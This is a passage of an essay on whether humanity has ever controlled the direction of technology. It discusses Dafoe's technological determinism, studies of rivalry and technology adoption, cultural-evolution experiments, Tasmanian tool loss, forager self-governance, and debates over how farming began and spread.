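Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" to label claims they want to dismiss. Dafoe objected to this in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), sorting the claims into types and arguing that they deserve to be taken seriously. He discussed several of the types in the interview.

Dafoe's easiest idea to accept is technological politics, in which people pursue political goals through the design of things. The straight boulevards of Paris, for example, made it easier for cavalry to reach a riot. In such cases the designer is in control. Momentum leaves people less freedom, because earlier investments limit what they can do later. Dafoe also includes Winner's idea of technological drift.

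The boldest claims are about trends over centuries. Transport gets faster, materials last longer, and archaeologists who dig deeper find the remains of simpler societies. Some of these trends don't seem to depend on what particular people decide. But a trend may also be steady because people want it. Life expectancy could rise for a century because almost everyone wants to live longer and many people work at it. Dafoe answers that not all the trends were welcome, and he cites farming, which seems to have left the typical person less healthy.

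### Choice up close, constraint from a distance

Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions depend on the scale they study. Those who follow a few engineers over a few years find arguments, dead ends and rival visions, and conclude that people shape technology, while those who compare whole societies over centuries are more likely to be determinists. He thinks both can be right at their own scale.

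He compares them to scientists studying water. One group finds that wind makes ripples, and another that thrown rocks make waves. A third person has travelled the world and noticed that the water is highest when the moon is overhead. The others shouldn't dismiss the moon theory just because nobody can yet say how the moon pulls on water, but they can reasonably ask for an explanation. Similarly, a determinist who points to a long trend still has to explain what leads millions of separate people to follow it.

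Dafoe's explanation is "military-economic adaptationism", the theory that economic and military competition constrains how societies develop. A potter can make whatever pots she likes. If she wants every town in the region to use them, she needs clay, labour and buyers, so she has to compete with other potters. Her town has to feed itself and pay for its walls, and sooner or later a neighbour with a better army may attack. At each level, some ways of living drop out that would have been perfectly possible at the level below. (In his thesis, Dafoe put the natural environment at the top, because a society can defeat all its rivals and still use up what it lives on.)

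Dafoe accepts the old reply to determinists that technology merely opens a door without making anyone go through it, but he adds that military and economic competition "forces us through". Most groups may be free to ignore a new technology at first, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

War is rare in most people's lives, and governments often adopt technology without having lost one. Dafoe accounts for this with "vicarious selection", a term he takes from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers can test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building a hundred planes and seeing which ones crash. Similarly, governments can imagine how they would do in a war and reject whatever they expect to lose with. This makes the theory more plausible but, as Dafoe acknowledges, harder to test. When a government modernises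 with no enemy in sight, Dafoe can say that it was anticipating one, and a critic can say that its leaders believed in progress.

Dafoe looked for a society that had openly resisted competitive pressure to adopt new technology. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who restricted firearms and limited contact with the outside world for about two centuries. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy guns to demand trade. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the new government that emerged set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that the sea had given Japan time that a country on the Asian steppe would not have had. Competition did end Japan's choice, but only after it had lasted some eight generations. Dafoe says that few other cases are so clear-cut.

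The 2015 paper treats this theory as a special case of a more general one, "sociotechnical selectionism", in which economic and military success is only one factor that can determine which technologies survive. Where rivals leave a society alone, its own tastes and beliefs may be the main factor, as the defenders of social shaping describe. A society's freedom to choose its technologies then depends on how much pressure its rivals put on it. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments.

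### Does rivalry between states speed up adoption?

If Dafoe is right, countries should take up technology faster when they have more to fear from one another. Milner and Solstad tested a closely related idea using records of 20 technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. They calculated how fast the number of units per person grew each year. They dropped a technology once it became outdated, so that a country didn't count as backward for sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived.

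To measure competition, they looked at how evenly power was spread among states. They took each state's average share of the world total of six things: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy use. From these shares they calculated a standard index of concentration:

*C* = √[(Σ*p*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

Here *p* is a state's share, Σ*p*² is the sum of the squared shares, and *n* is the number of states. The index is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. Its observed values ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. Milner and Solstad argue that a low index means more competition, because states of similar strength are more likely to challenge one another. They find that wars and armed disputes were more common when the index was low.

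Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. If an index of this concentration fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the expected growth in use rose from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. At the higher rate, telephones per person would double in about 12 years instead of 16. A comparable change in how democratic a country was had a smaller effect.

Milner and Solstad argue that new technology threatens established businesses, which lobby governments to block it, and that governments are less willing to oblige when they feel threatened from abroad. Sweden's parliament, for example, refused to fund railways for more than 25 years, but agreed soon after the Crimean War broke out in 1853. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. People had known for years that trains could move troops, but defence now seemed more urgent.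 Consistent with this explanation, the effect grew by about 20% when Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use in a conflict.

The evidence has weaknesses. The main analysis has 82,567 observations, but every country shares the same concentration score in a given year, so there are fewer than 200 separate values, each close to the one before. The link between concentration and adoption also appears in yearly world averages, and changes in concentration came before changes in adoption, not the other way round. Still, there is only one world history to study, and something else that changed slowly over those two centuries could have affected both. The concentration index also counts steel and energy, which are partly measures of technology, although the result held when Milner and Solstad removed them. They counted only physical technology, so the study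 can't show whether competition also spreads ways of organising work.

Even if the effect is real, it shows only that competition speeds up adoption, and people may have wanted the technology anyway. In Milner and Solstad's model, consumers welcome the new technology and established firms oppose it. Foreign rivalry then helps the public get technology that those firms were blocking, which is hardly a loss of control for the public. The study also suggests that the pressure varies. By the same estimate, adoption slowed to about 2.9% a year when concentration was one standard deviation above its average. Governments then had more freedom to delay adoption, but technology kept spreading.

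### Who decides what counts as an advantage?

MacKenzie and Wajcman argue that people decide what counts as an advantage, and object that explanations based on competition treat some technologies as inherently advantageous. Even when a firm adopts a machine purely to save money, the firm's costs depend on how its society works. Employers typically pay women less than men, so a machine that replaces women has to be cheaper than one that replaces men to be worth buying. In the Soviet Union, managers earned rewards for meeting quarterly production targets, which made it risky to stop and retool for a better product. In France in 1784, an admirer praised the brocade loom because it employed twice as many workers as the plain loom, which an English manufacturer would probably have seen as a reason to avoid it.

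They accept that rivalry can compel people, writing that war and the threat of war "act coercively to force technological change" and that international economic competition does the same. But they object to the idea that technology pushes society from outside, because the pressure comes from markets and states that people made.

Dafoe can accept most of this. On his theory, a society may define advantage however it likes, but only for as long as its resources and rivals allow. His example is Hughes's work on British electricity. Small local suppliers suited British ideas about local democracy, and they survived until their costs became too great under the pressure of war. (In the interview he dates the change to the Second World War, but Parliament had already provided for a national grid in 1926, so the First World War is more likely.) The Soviet case also supports his theory more than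 his critics' view. Soviet planners defined success in their own way, and MacKenzie and Wajcman themselves say that the resulting lack of innovation contributed to the collapse of the Soviet system. But that system lasted about seventy years, so competition can take decades to have this effect.

The objection is strongest for the form a technology takes. Competition may leave a state unable to refuse missiles but still able to decide what kind to build. American and Soviet engineers both started from the German V-2 and developed significantly different missiles. In the United States, Hughes recounts, one laboratory pursued accuracy above all, while others cared more about reliability and cost. Historians have found similar freedom in the design of peacetime goods such as the bicycle. In terms of the standards for control, a society under heavy competitive pressure can lose the power to refuse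 a technology but still choose its design.

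## Did humans have control in prehistory?

Most of the evidence about competitive pressure comes from recent centuries, when states already fought wars and firms already undercut one another. Edward Lee and Tom Murphy think humanity had no control over technology even before then.

Lee has written software for 40 years, and for most of that time he believed his programs were his own creations. In *Are We Losing Control?* he compares this to taking credit for a bag of groceries because he drove it home from the supermarket, when centuries of work on cars, farming and trade had made the food available to him. He argues that programmers' tools and languages shape a program more than their deliberate decisions do, and that its users affect it at least as much. He suggests that teenagers may have done more than engineers to shape Facebook. He therefore sees designers as "agents of mutation" in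 a Darwinian process. Like the boatbuilders of Brittany, they supply the variations, and use determines which survive.

Murphy argues that competition forced tribes to adopt fire. A tribe with fire could cook food that others couldn't eat, keep warm, drive game out of cover and use fire as a weapon. A tribe that refused fire would lose to one that had it, and Murphy thinks the same has been true of every major technology since. He writes that humans never met to debate whether to adopt fire, and that a debate would have made no difference because the tribes that opted out would have disappeared.

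This is plausible, but archaeologists have no record of a tribe that refused fire and died out as a result. People may have adopted fire simply because they liked being warm. Murphy's argument also applies only where rivals live close enough to compete. He doesn't think the situation is hopeless, since people who understand how it arose might still learn to direct technology.

### Steering without designing

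Lee infers that nobody controls technology from the claim that nobody designs it as a whole. This doesn't follow, because people can control a process of variation and selection if they do the selecting with a goal in mind. Nobody planned the greyhound, and for most of its history breeders knew nothing about genes, but they wanted fast dogs, mated the fastest ones they had, and got faster dogs. The boat builders in Brittany presumably had a goal too, even though the sea did not, and they could see which boats came home.

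Lee partly accepts this. Right after writing that we never had control, he adds that we can nudge the process, and that gentle nudging can turn even a supertanker. But a captain who can reliably turn a ship where he wants controls it, however slowly it turns, so Lee's conclusion depends on the nudges being unreliable. He seems to think they are, because he compares steering technology to driving on roads that shift with every turn. In a later version of the essay, he answers the question of whether humans are in control with "not really", which is easier to defend than "never".

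His main example is privacy law. He thinks it has failed because it tries to change how companies behave, when users will give up their privacy even if the small print states what will happen to their data. He would put as much effort into educating the public, who on this view have some control but are using it badly.

Lee calls it absurd to think of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything, and moves on to engineers, investors and politicians. His answer about humanity as a whole doesn't depend on evolution. But prehistoric humans were far fewer, and they lived in groups small enough to talk everything over. To know whether they could steer their technology, it helps to know whether they did the selecting themselves and understood what they were selecting.

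### Canoes

Rogers and Ehrlich, in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change* (2008), tested an idea close to Alain's on the canoes of ten Polynesian island groups and Fiji. They used 1930s descriptions of traditional designs to record which of 134 features each group's canoes had. They classed 96 features as functional, such as how builders attached the outrigger, and 38 as symbolic, such as carved figureheads. They then calculated a distance between the designs of each pair of island groups by dividing the number of features that only one of the two had by the number that at least one had. If two groups had 40 features between them and shared 30, the distance was 0.25.

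The functional features differed less from island to island, so Rogers and Ehrlich concluded that they had changed more slowly since people began to settle Polynesia 2,500 to 3,000 years ago. To test whether this could be chance, they shuffled the features between the two categories 10,000 times and found a difference as large only 56 times. They explain the slower change by the fact that a bad change to a hull could drown the crew, while a bad carving harmed nobody. Models of ocean voyages suggest that as many as half of those who set out may have died.

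However, Rogers and Ehrlich predicted only that the two rates would differ, so they would also have counted faster change in the functional features as a sign of selection. Builders who understood hulls well and were careful with them would also have changed them slowly. Rogers and Ehrlich acknowledge this, and *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* agrees that the effects of selection are hard to separate from people's preferences about what to copy. Rogers and Ehrlich also did not measure whether the canoes got better.

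*The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* describes another way to tell design from blind copying, proposed by the anthropologist Robert Boyd. If people solve problems by intelligent design, they should ignore their ancestors' practices unless those still work best, so history should leave few traces. On this test, the canoes aren't clear evidence of blind copying, because neither kind of feature follows the islanders' family tree. But that may only mean the islanders borrowed from their neighbours.

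### A wheel on a track

Maxime Derex and colleagues studied understanding more directly in a 2019 experiment with French students. A wheel with four spokes rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke carried a weight, which students could move in or out to make the wheel roll faster. They worked in chains of five, with five attempts each, and each student saw the last two arrangements the previous student had tried and the wheel's speed with each. Afterwards, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which in each pair would be faster.

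Over the five "generations", the average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 to 146 metres an hour (the maximum possible was about 154). The average test score stayed around 4.5 out of 10. In other chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved no faster, and a student who inherited a theory about one aspect of the wheel tended to explore only that aspect. Derex and colleagues concluded that a technology can get better over generations without anyone understanding it better.

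Two other teams repeated the experiment and disagreed. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, by a member of a team in Lyon, points out that the test offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have lost marks for that reason alone. The Lyon team built its own wheel, removed that option, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

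Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the wheel experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*). They scored participants' written theories, which improved over the first four generations. People with better theories also tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the test of wheel pairs were unrelated to either theory scores or wheel speed. They argue that the test was flawed because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

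They also doubt that any version of the experiment reveals much about prehistory. Participants moved the weights through a computer, and some were surprised to learn that the wheel in front of them was real. A forager learning to make a bow has handled wood and string since childhood and may go hungry if the bow is bad.

Evidence from real bows is more useful. Researchers interviewed bow-makers among the Hadza, who hunt with bows in Tanzania, and compared their beliefs about bows with what engineers know. According to *Cultural evolution* (2021), the result suggests that sophisticated technology can evolve without *complete* causal understanding. This claim is weaker than Derex and colleagues' and probably closer to the truth. Prehistoric hunters in southern Africa poisoned their arrows. According to The Past's *Technological evolution* (2026), Högberg thinks this required planning and a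 grasp of cause and effect.

### Cassava

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a technology that would be very hard to work out by reasoning. Bitter cassava is a root crop that releases cyanide. To make the roots safe to eat, Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash them, boil the liquid, and leave the fibre and starch for two days before baking them. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who skipped the other steps would notice nothing wrong at first. Chronic poisoning can take years to appear, and by then she would have little reason to blame the skipped steps. The Portuguese took cassava to Africa without the full procedure, and some communities there still suffer from cyanide poisoning.

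Cassava is a farmed crop, but foragers had the same problem with poisonous wild plants. A cook who follows the recipe reliably gets safe food, so she has some control over the result even if she can't explain why the recipe works. But she can't safely change it when firewood runs short, because she doesn't know which step she can leave out. She meets one requirement for control, the ability to achieve a goal, but lacks another, a model that would let her adapt when circumstances change.

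How well prehistoric toolmakers understood their tools matters less for humanity's control of technology than these disputes suggest. A bow-maker who knew exactly why his bow worked could make a better one, but he couldn't decide whether people on the other side of the mountains would have bows.

### How Tasmania may have lost its tools

People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut Tasmania off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the islanders' toolkit had only about 24 items, according to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004). People on the mainland had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago the ratio was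 one to fifteen, and bone tools disappeared about 500 years later.

Henrich explains this by the number of people who could learn from one another. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners end up worse than their model, but through luck or experiment a few end up better. In a bigger group, the best of the new learners is likely to be better too. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

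Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *α* is how far a typical copy falls short, *β* is how much the copies vary, and *N* is the number of learners. Suppose *β* is 1, and that the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800, which is Henrich's rough estimate for Tasmania once he leaves out children, the old, and the sex that doesn't practise the skill.

| Change in average skill per generation | 4,000 learners | 800 learners |
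|---|---|---|
| Easy skill (*α* = 6) | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| Hard skill (*α* = 8) | +0.9 | −0.7 |

In the smaller group, the easy skill keeps improving, but more slowly. The hard skill needs about 1,670 learners to stay level, more than the group has, so it decays. This would explain how Tasmanians' stone tools could get slightly better while their more complicated tools disappeared. In the model, nets get worse even though everyone wants good ones and copies the best net-maker. If Henrich is right, people can lose a technology, as well as gain one, without anyone deciding to.

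Many archaeologists and anthropologists dispute Henrich's account. Read argues in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the Tasmanians' tools met their needs, and that people more likely drop skills when they change how they get their food. Henrich had already compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. The climate there is at least as harsh, and foragers there lived on similar animals, but they had bows, barbed spears, fishing nets and sewn clothing. They also kept in touch with larger populations to the north.

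Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the model and the evidence. They say that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are easy to make. You break a long bone and rub the end on something rough. The islanders went on making things that were much harder to make, such as woven baskets and waterproof shelters. Vaesen and colleagues also credit the Tasmanians with seaworthy bark canoes, while Henrich describes crude rafts that women pulled along as they swam.

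Vaesen and colleagues also object that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best craftsman. Henrich had anticipated this objection. In his model, if people sometimes copy their parents and otherwise copy the best craftsman, change is slower, but the hard skill still needs the same number of learners. The effect disappears only if nobody seeks out the best craftsman. Vaesen and colleagues reply that there is no good evidence that ancient people sought out the best craftsman.

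Tests on other societies mostly count against Henrich's model. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause, such as the risk of food running out. Only two linked larger populations to more complex technology, and both were of food-producing societies. *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that, for hunter-gatherers, risk predicts the complexity of a toolkit better than population density does. Henrich's model shows how people could lose a skill without choosing to, but it's doubtful that this happened in Tasmania.

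The idea of Tasmanian decline also has an ugly history. Henrich relied heavily on the archaeologist Rhys Jones, who thought isolation had set the islanders on a path to ruin. The magazine Inside Story describes how a film about the Tasmanians combined this view with a story of their extinction, though Aboriginal Tasmanians still live in Tasmania.

If Read is right, Tasmanians gave up some tools because they had no use for them, which is closer to a choice. Each family could still have made that choice separately. One possible exception is fish. When Europeans offered the islanders fish, they refused it with disgust, though they accepted other food. If their ancestors had once eaten fish, as Jones believed, they may at some point have adopted a taboo, which would be a way for a whole society to refuse something. (Some archaeologists think the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals,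 in which case there may have been no fishing to give up.)

On either account, Tasmania shows a limit to Murphy's argument. Its people lived for about ten thousand years without many of the tools their mainland neighbours had, and no rival group replaced them, because none could cross the water.

### What a foraging band could refuse

Some anthropologists think that small groups of foragers had a good deal of control over their own lives. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Christopher Boehm describes how these groups criticised, mocked, disobeyed or expelled people who tried to dominate others, and in extreme cases killed them. Boehm calls this a "reverse dominance hierarchy" because the group dominates anyone who tries to rule it.

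They could police the use of technology in the same way. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived with the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest, who hunt by joining their nets in a long arc and driving animals into it. One day a man named Cephu secretly set his net in front of the others to catch the first animals. When the camp found out, people ridiculed him and told him he could go and live by himself. He apologised and gave up his meat. Like the farmers' council, the group had a shared rule, noticed that someone had broken it, and enforced it. The Mbuti did this the same day and without meters.

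Weapons may even have helped people govern themselves. Boehm suggests that they made bullying dangerous, since a weak man with a spear could kill a stronger man who was asleep. If so, weapons gave the group more control over its strongest members.

Larger groups could sometimes do the same. David Graeber and David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), describe peoples of the North American Plains who appointed police for the great bison hunts. The police could whip a hunter who put the hunt at risk, and they lost their powers when the season ended. These peoples controlled how hundreds of people organised their work, which counts as technology here. But they lived in recent centuries and had horses, and most of Boehm's evidence also comes from societies that anthropologists could visit, so ancient bands may have been different.

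If ancient bands did govern themselves this way, they had some control over the direction of technology within the camp. The Mbuti, for example, could keep net hunting from making one family rich at the others' expense. A band could probably also refuse a new tool. But Cephu's camp had no say in whether other camps hunted with nets, or how nets would affect the forest's animals over the next thousand years. The camp governed the use of technology among people who knew one another, and anyone who hated its rules could try to join another camp.

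Bands also had no way of noticing slow changes. If better spears had raised the catch by 1% every thousand years, it would have doubled after 70,000 years. Animals might have become scarce, but no one would have seen any difference in their own lifetime. Even a band that could enforce any rule would not have known there was a decision to make.

### Fire and copying as possible dates

Humanity's small population before farming would not by itself have given it control over technology. A few thousand foragers scattered across a continent, in bands that seldom met, could not set a common goal or tell whether they were reaching it.

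Another problem with Blackmore's date of about 2 million years ago is that, before the first imitators began to copy one another, there was hardly any technology whose direction anyone could have controlled. Pandora lost control when she opened the box because she could have left it closed, but the first imitators had no such choice. If Blackmore is right about the importance of copying, she has dated the start of technological development rather than a loss of control over it.

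Humans don't seem to have had control in the long period that followed either. They made similar stone handaxes for more than a million years, and the pace of change rose sharply only after handaxes disappeared, between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago. *The acheulean handaxe* questions whether toolmakers learned the design entirely from one another. They may have inherited part of it genetically, as some birds inherit their song. In that case, handaxes changed so little partly because nobody was choosing their design. One explanation for the faster change afterwards is that human brains gained new abilities, such as better causal reasoning, which would have given individuals more control over their tools.

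Fire is a better candidate, because people may have lost the option of giving it up. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argued in *Catching Fire* (2009) that human bodies adapted to cooked food, with smaller teeth and shorter guts, until people could no longer live well on raw food in the wild. The first people to cook could have stopped, while their distant descendants could not. (When this happened is uncertain, since the changes in the body that Wrangham points to are much older than most of the clear evidence of hearths.)

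That is a real loss by the standard of reversal, but humanity as a whole had never been able to use the option it lost. A band could let its fire go out, but no one could have decided for the species whether to depend on cooking, and the change took too many generations for anyone to notice. Fire and copying therefore began processes that nobody steered, and neither took control away from humanity. Bands probably could make and enforce rules about tools in their own camps, and they could keep that ability for as long as they could feed themselves, move away from their neighbours and settle their own quarrels.

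## Did farming take the choice away?

A foraging band that disliked its neighbours could often move away from them. That became harder after people began to farm, which they first did in south-west Asia about 11,500 years ago. Assadi's argument that nobody chose this change runs as follows:

1. Farmers get more food than foragers from the same land, so their communities can grow larger.
2. Growing communities of farmers come into conflict with foragers over land, and the farmers usually win because there are more of them.
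3. The foragers move away, die or take up farming themselves.
4. After thousands of years, nearly everyone in the world is a farmer.
5. Most people would probably not have chosen this, because early farmers ate worse and had more disease than foragers.

The first four steps explain how farming could spread without anyone wanting a world of farmers. The fifth, a claim about what people wanted, is the hardest to check. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, from Hear This Idea, Assadi points out that nobody left memoirs about reluctantly becoming a farmer, and he acknowledges that farming may have been better.

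### The "worst mistake"

In *The Worst Mistake In The History Of The Human Race* (1987), the American scientist Jared Diamond blamed farming for malnutrition, epidemics, inequality and tyranny. He reported that one group of Kalahari Bushmen spent only 12 to 19 hours a week getting food. One Bushman, when asked why he hadn't taken up farming like his neighbours, replied that there was no need when the world had so many mongongo nuts.

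Assadi answers that farming was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. Similarly, a driver hasn't made a mistake if a flood, rather than her own steering, carries her car the wrong way.

Diamond's own account supports this correction. He thought that populations grew at the end of the ice ages until each band had to either limit its numbers or produce more food. The bands that chose to produce more food outbred the others, then drove them off or killed them, since a hundred malnourished farmers can outfight one healthy hunter. He concluded that "we chose the latter", but in his account the bands chose separately, and those that decided against farming lost their land.

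A single band could still have made a mistake, if it planted crops so that everyone would have more to eat and its descendants had less. But Freethought Blogs' *Agriculture was a mistake…except to the 7 billion people who wouldn’t exist* (2016) objects that Diamond never defines "mistake", and its title points to a fact he leaves out, that most people alive today owe their existence to farming. This objection has less force against Assadi, who says in the interview that he cares most about whether anyone could have chosen beforehand, not about whether the result was good.

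### Were early farmers worse off?

Much of Diamond's evidence came from skeletons. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people turned to intensive maize farming around 1150, archaeologists dug up about 800 of them. Compared with the foragers before them, the farmers had nearly 50% more enamel defects in their teeth, a sign of childhood malnutrition, and three times as many bone lesions from infection. Life expectancy at birth seems to have dropped from about 26 years to 19. (That last figure is less reliable than it looks. A growing population has more babies and therefore more infant graves, so the average age in a cemetery can fall even if nobody's chances of survival get worse.)

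Height is another clue, because children who are often hungry or ill tend to grow up shorter. Diamond wrote that men in Greece and Turkey averaged 5 feet 9 inches towards the end of the ice ages and 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC. But height also depends on genes. According to *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia*, European foragers were genetically tall. If people with genes for shorter height moved in and replaced them, the average would fall even if everyone stayed healthy.

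Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the two causes. They estimated the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans from their bones and compared each with the height predicted from that person's DNA. After accounting for genes, people of the Neolithic, the period when farming arrived, were 3.82 cm shorter than the foragers before them. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. By the Iron Age, people had regained 3.27 cm.

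This result is fragile. Only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming, and the genetic score explained only about 8% of the variation in height. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.82 cm, and the probability of a gap that large arising by chance rose to 12%, though they think this adjustment partly counts the same genes twice. They also discuss an earlier study with far more skeletons, which found that Europe's last foragers and first farmers were about equally tall.

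Most other studies agree with Diamond about the direction of the change. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that later research has largely confirmed that height declined with farming, though there are occasional exceptions. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 skeletons from central and south-east Europe and found that growth suffered when farming arrived and took some 6,000 years to recover (*Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*).

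So early farmers were probably less healthy in many places, though the difference in height may have been a few centimetres rather than the six inches that Diamond reported. It is harder to judge whether they were worse off overall, since bones don't show how much people liked having a house or a full granary. Foragers may not have been safer. Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?* doubts that they had less murder, rape and enslavement than farmers did.

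### Did planting pay?

The evidence for Assadi's first step is strong. *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (Bowles and Choi, 2019) cites an estimate that one hectare of wheat in early Neolithic Europe could supply more than two-thirds of the calories a family of five needed. Foragers used about 60 square kilometres per family. Planting 1% of that area, or 60 hectares, with wheat could feed at least 40 families.

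But land was plentiful when farming began, so people had little reason to save it and more reason to save work. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, Bowles (2011) compared the calories people get per hour of work from 15 hand-grown crops and in five foraging populations. He included the time spent processing food and growing grain that they later lost in storage or kept for seed. Foraging returned 1,662 calories an hour and cultivation 1,041. A family that needs 10,000 calories a day would have to forage for about 6 hours or farm for 9.6.

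Farming was also riskier. A family that lives on two crops can lose much of its food in one bad season, while foragers can turn to other plants and animals. Farmers also have to work for months before they can eat what they grow. After allowing for risk and delay, Bowles put the return on cultivation at 58% of the return on foraging.

These data come from recent peoples, and the five foraging figures vary widely. But most of the likely errors make early farming look better than it was. Recent farmers have metal tools and crops that people have been improving for thousands of years, while recent foragers mostly live on land that farmers didn't want.

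Bowles and Choi report that the population of the Levant had been flat or falling for almost eight centuries before farming began there, and that the climate was getting better for plants. This counts against Diamond's view that population growth forced people to farm. Bowles suggests instead that a forager could gain by farming a little. Suppose she spends her last hour of work each day gathering tiny seeds and gets only 700 calories. If she could get 1,000 by spending that hour on a garden with good soil nearby, she should plant one. But she should keep hunting gazelle, and as she plants more, she has to use worse soil and give up better wild food.

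This explains why people would keep a small garden, but not why they would spend their lives farming. Bowles thinks that relying mainly on crops was worthwhile in a few unusual places, and that farming spread from there for other reasons. Settled women could raise more children, and farmers with stores to protect may have invested more in weapons. If he is right, the first farmers may have chosen sensibly, but we still need something like Assadi's explanation for the spread of farming to everyone else.

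### The trouble with sharing

Foragers typically share any food that comes in large amounts, such as a big animal. Suppose ten families follow this rule, and one of them plants a plot that yields 60 kilos of grain. It has to share the harvest, so it ends up with 6 kilos. With the same work, the family could have gathered 40 kilos of wild seeds, a little at a time, and kept them all. It would do better not to plant, although planting produces more food.

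About half a century ago, two men of the Batek, foragers in Malaysia, planted some rice. The rest of the group harvested it, and the two felt obliged to share it with everyone. They gave up farming. Bowles and Choi think that sharing rules like this blocked farming in many places. One family couldn't change the rules alone, because owning a crop is worth little unless the neighbours respect ownership.

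The Batek camp complicates the idea that foragers refused farming. It never decided against rice, but its customs made planting pointless, just as buying a new kind of video player is pointless when everyone else in town has the old kind. So a society can be locked into foraging as well as farming.

Bowles and Choi think that farming usually started among foragers who had settled beside rich supplies of fish or game and already owned their houses and stores, so they could extend the same ownership rules to crops. In a small group the change might have happened by chance, but in a village of a hundred families that would probably have taken too long. They suggest that the villagers may have talked it over and agreed on it. Some of the earliest farming villages had large buildings that archaeologists think people used for meetings. If villagers did decide this way, a few communities deliberately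 chose farming as a group.

### Did foragers convert or disappear?

Assadi cites a 1991 study by Robert Sokal and colleagues to show that competition spread farming. They had to infer ancient migrations from the genes of living Europeans, but geneticists can now read DNA from ancient skeletons.

In Europe, the new evidence mostly supports him. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion* (2025) combined ancient DNA with computer simulations and found that farming spread mainly because farmers moved, and that foragers took it up only to a limited extent. Between 6500 and 4000 BC, descendants of farmers from western Anatolia came to account for 70 to 100% of ancestry in most regions, according to Millet News' *Ancient DNA* (2026).

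The details are less brutal than those numbers may make them seem. Researchers in Geneva used DNA from 67 prehistoric people to simulate the farmers' advance through central Europe (*Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, 2025). The University of Geneva's *In the Neolithic, agriculture established itself gradually* reports that farmers and foragers rarely had children together at first, but did so more often over time. It also puts the farmers' effective population (roughly, the number of people who passed on their genes) at five times the foragers'.

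In parts of north-western Europe, many foragers seem to have taken up farming themselves, since forager ancestry stayed high there even as farming practices spread. Women from farming communities probably brought the knowledge when they married into forager groups (thetimes.gr, 2026). These foragers may well have liked what they adopted.

DNA can show that one population replaced another, but not how. Farmers may have killed foragers, pushed them onto poorer land, or raised more children. The advance was also slow. Fort (2024), in *Interbreeding and demic diffusion in the spread of the Neolithic in Europe*, uses models of how pre-industrial farmers moved and multiplied to estimate a speed of about 1 km a year, or about 25 km in a generation. So the evidence is better for Assadi's third step than for his second, in which farmers win fights over land. Europe is also a case where farming arrived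 from elsewhere. In the places where people invented farming, the first farmers were foragers who had taken it up.

### Farming a little, for a very long time

In *The Dawn of Everything*, Graeber and Wengrow argue that for thousands of years people farmed when it suited them, combined it with hunting and gathering, and often gave it up. They reject the idea that farming trapped humanity.

The slow domestication of cereals is one of Graeber and Wengrow's main pieces of evidence. A wild cereal changes when people keep sowing the seed they have harvested, because they unintentionally favour plants that hold on to their grain. Experiments suggest that domestication could take fewer than ten human generations, but it often took far longer. Bowles mentions that rice in China took as many as 5,000 years. Graeber and Wengrow think this was because people weren't trying very hard. They kept gathering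 wild plants, and they sowed seed in the mud that rivers left behind after floods, which saved them the work of clearing and digging.

Archaeologists have found similarly slow change elsewhere. About 14,000 years ago, people in western Syria cut wild cereals with sickles, but *Wild cereal harvesting ca. 14,000 years ago at Jeftelik (Western Syria)* concludes that this was a minor part of how they got plant food, which was flexible. *A systematic review of wild grass exploitation* notes that many scholars now see the change to farming in the Fertile Crescent as a long process that differed from area to area. According to *The Role of Humans in a Protracted Transition From Hunting-Gathering*, the change probably happened in small steps, each giving people somewhat more secure control over their food. People could therefore gain control of their crops at every step without anyone foreseeing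 the eventual result.

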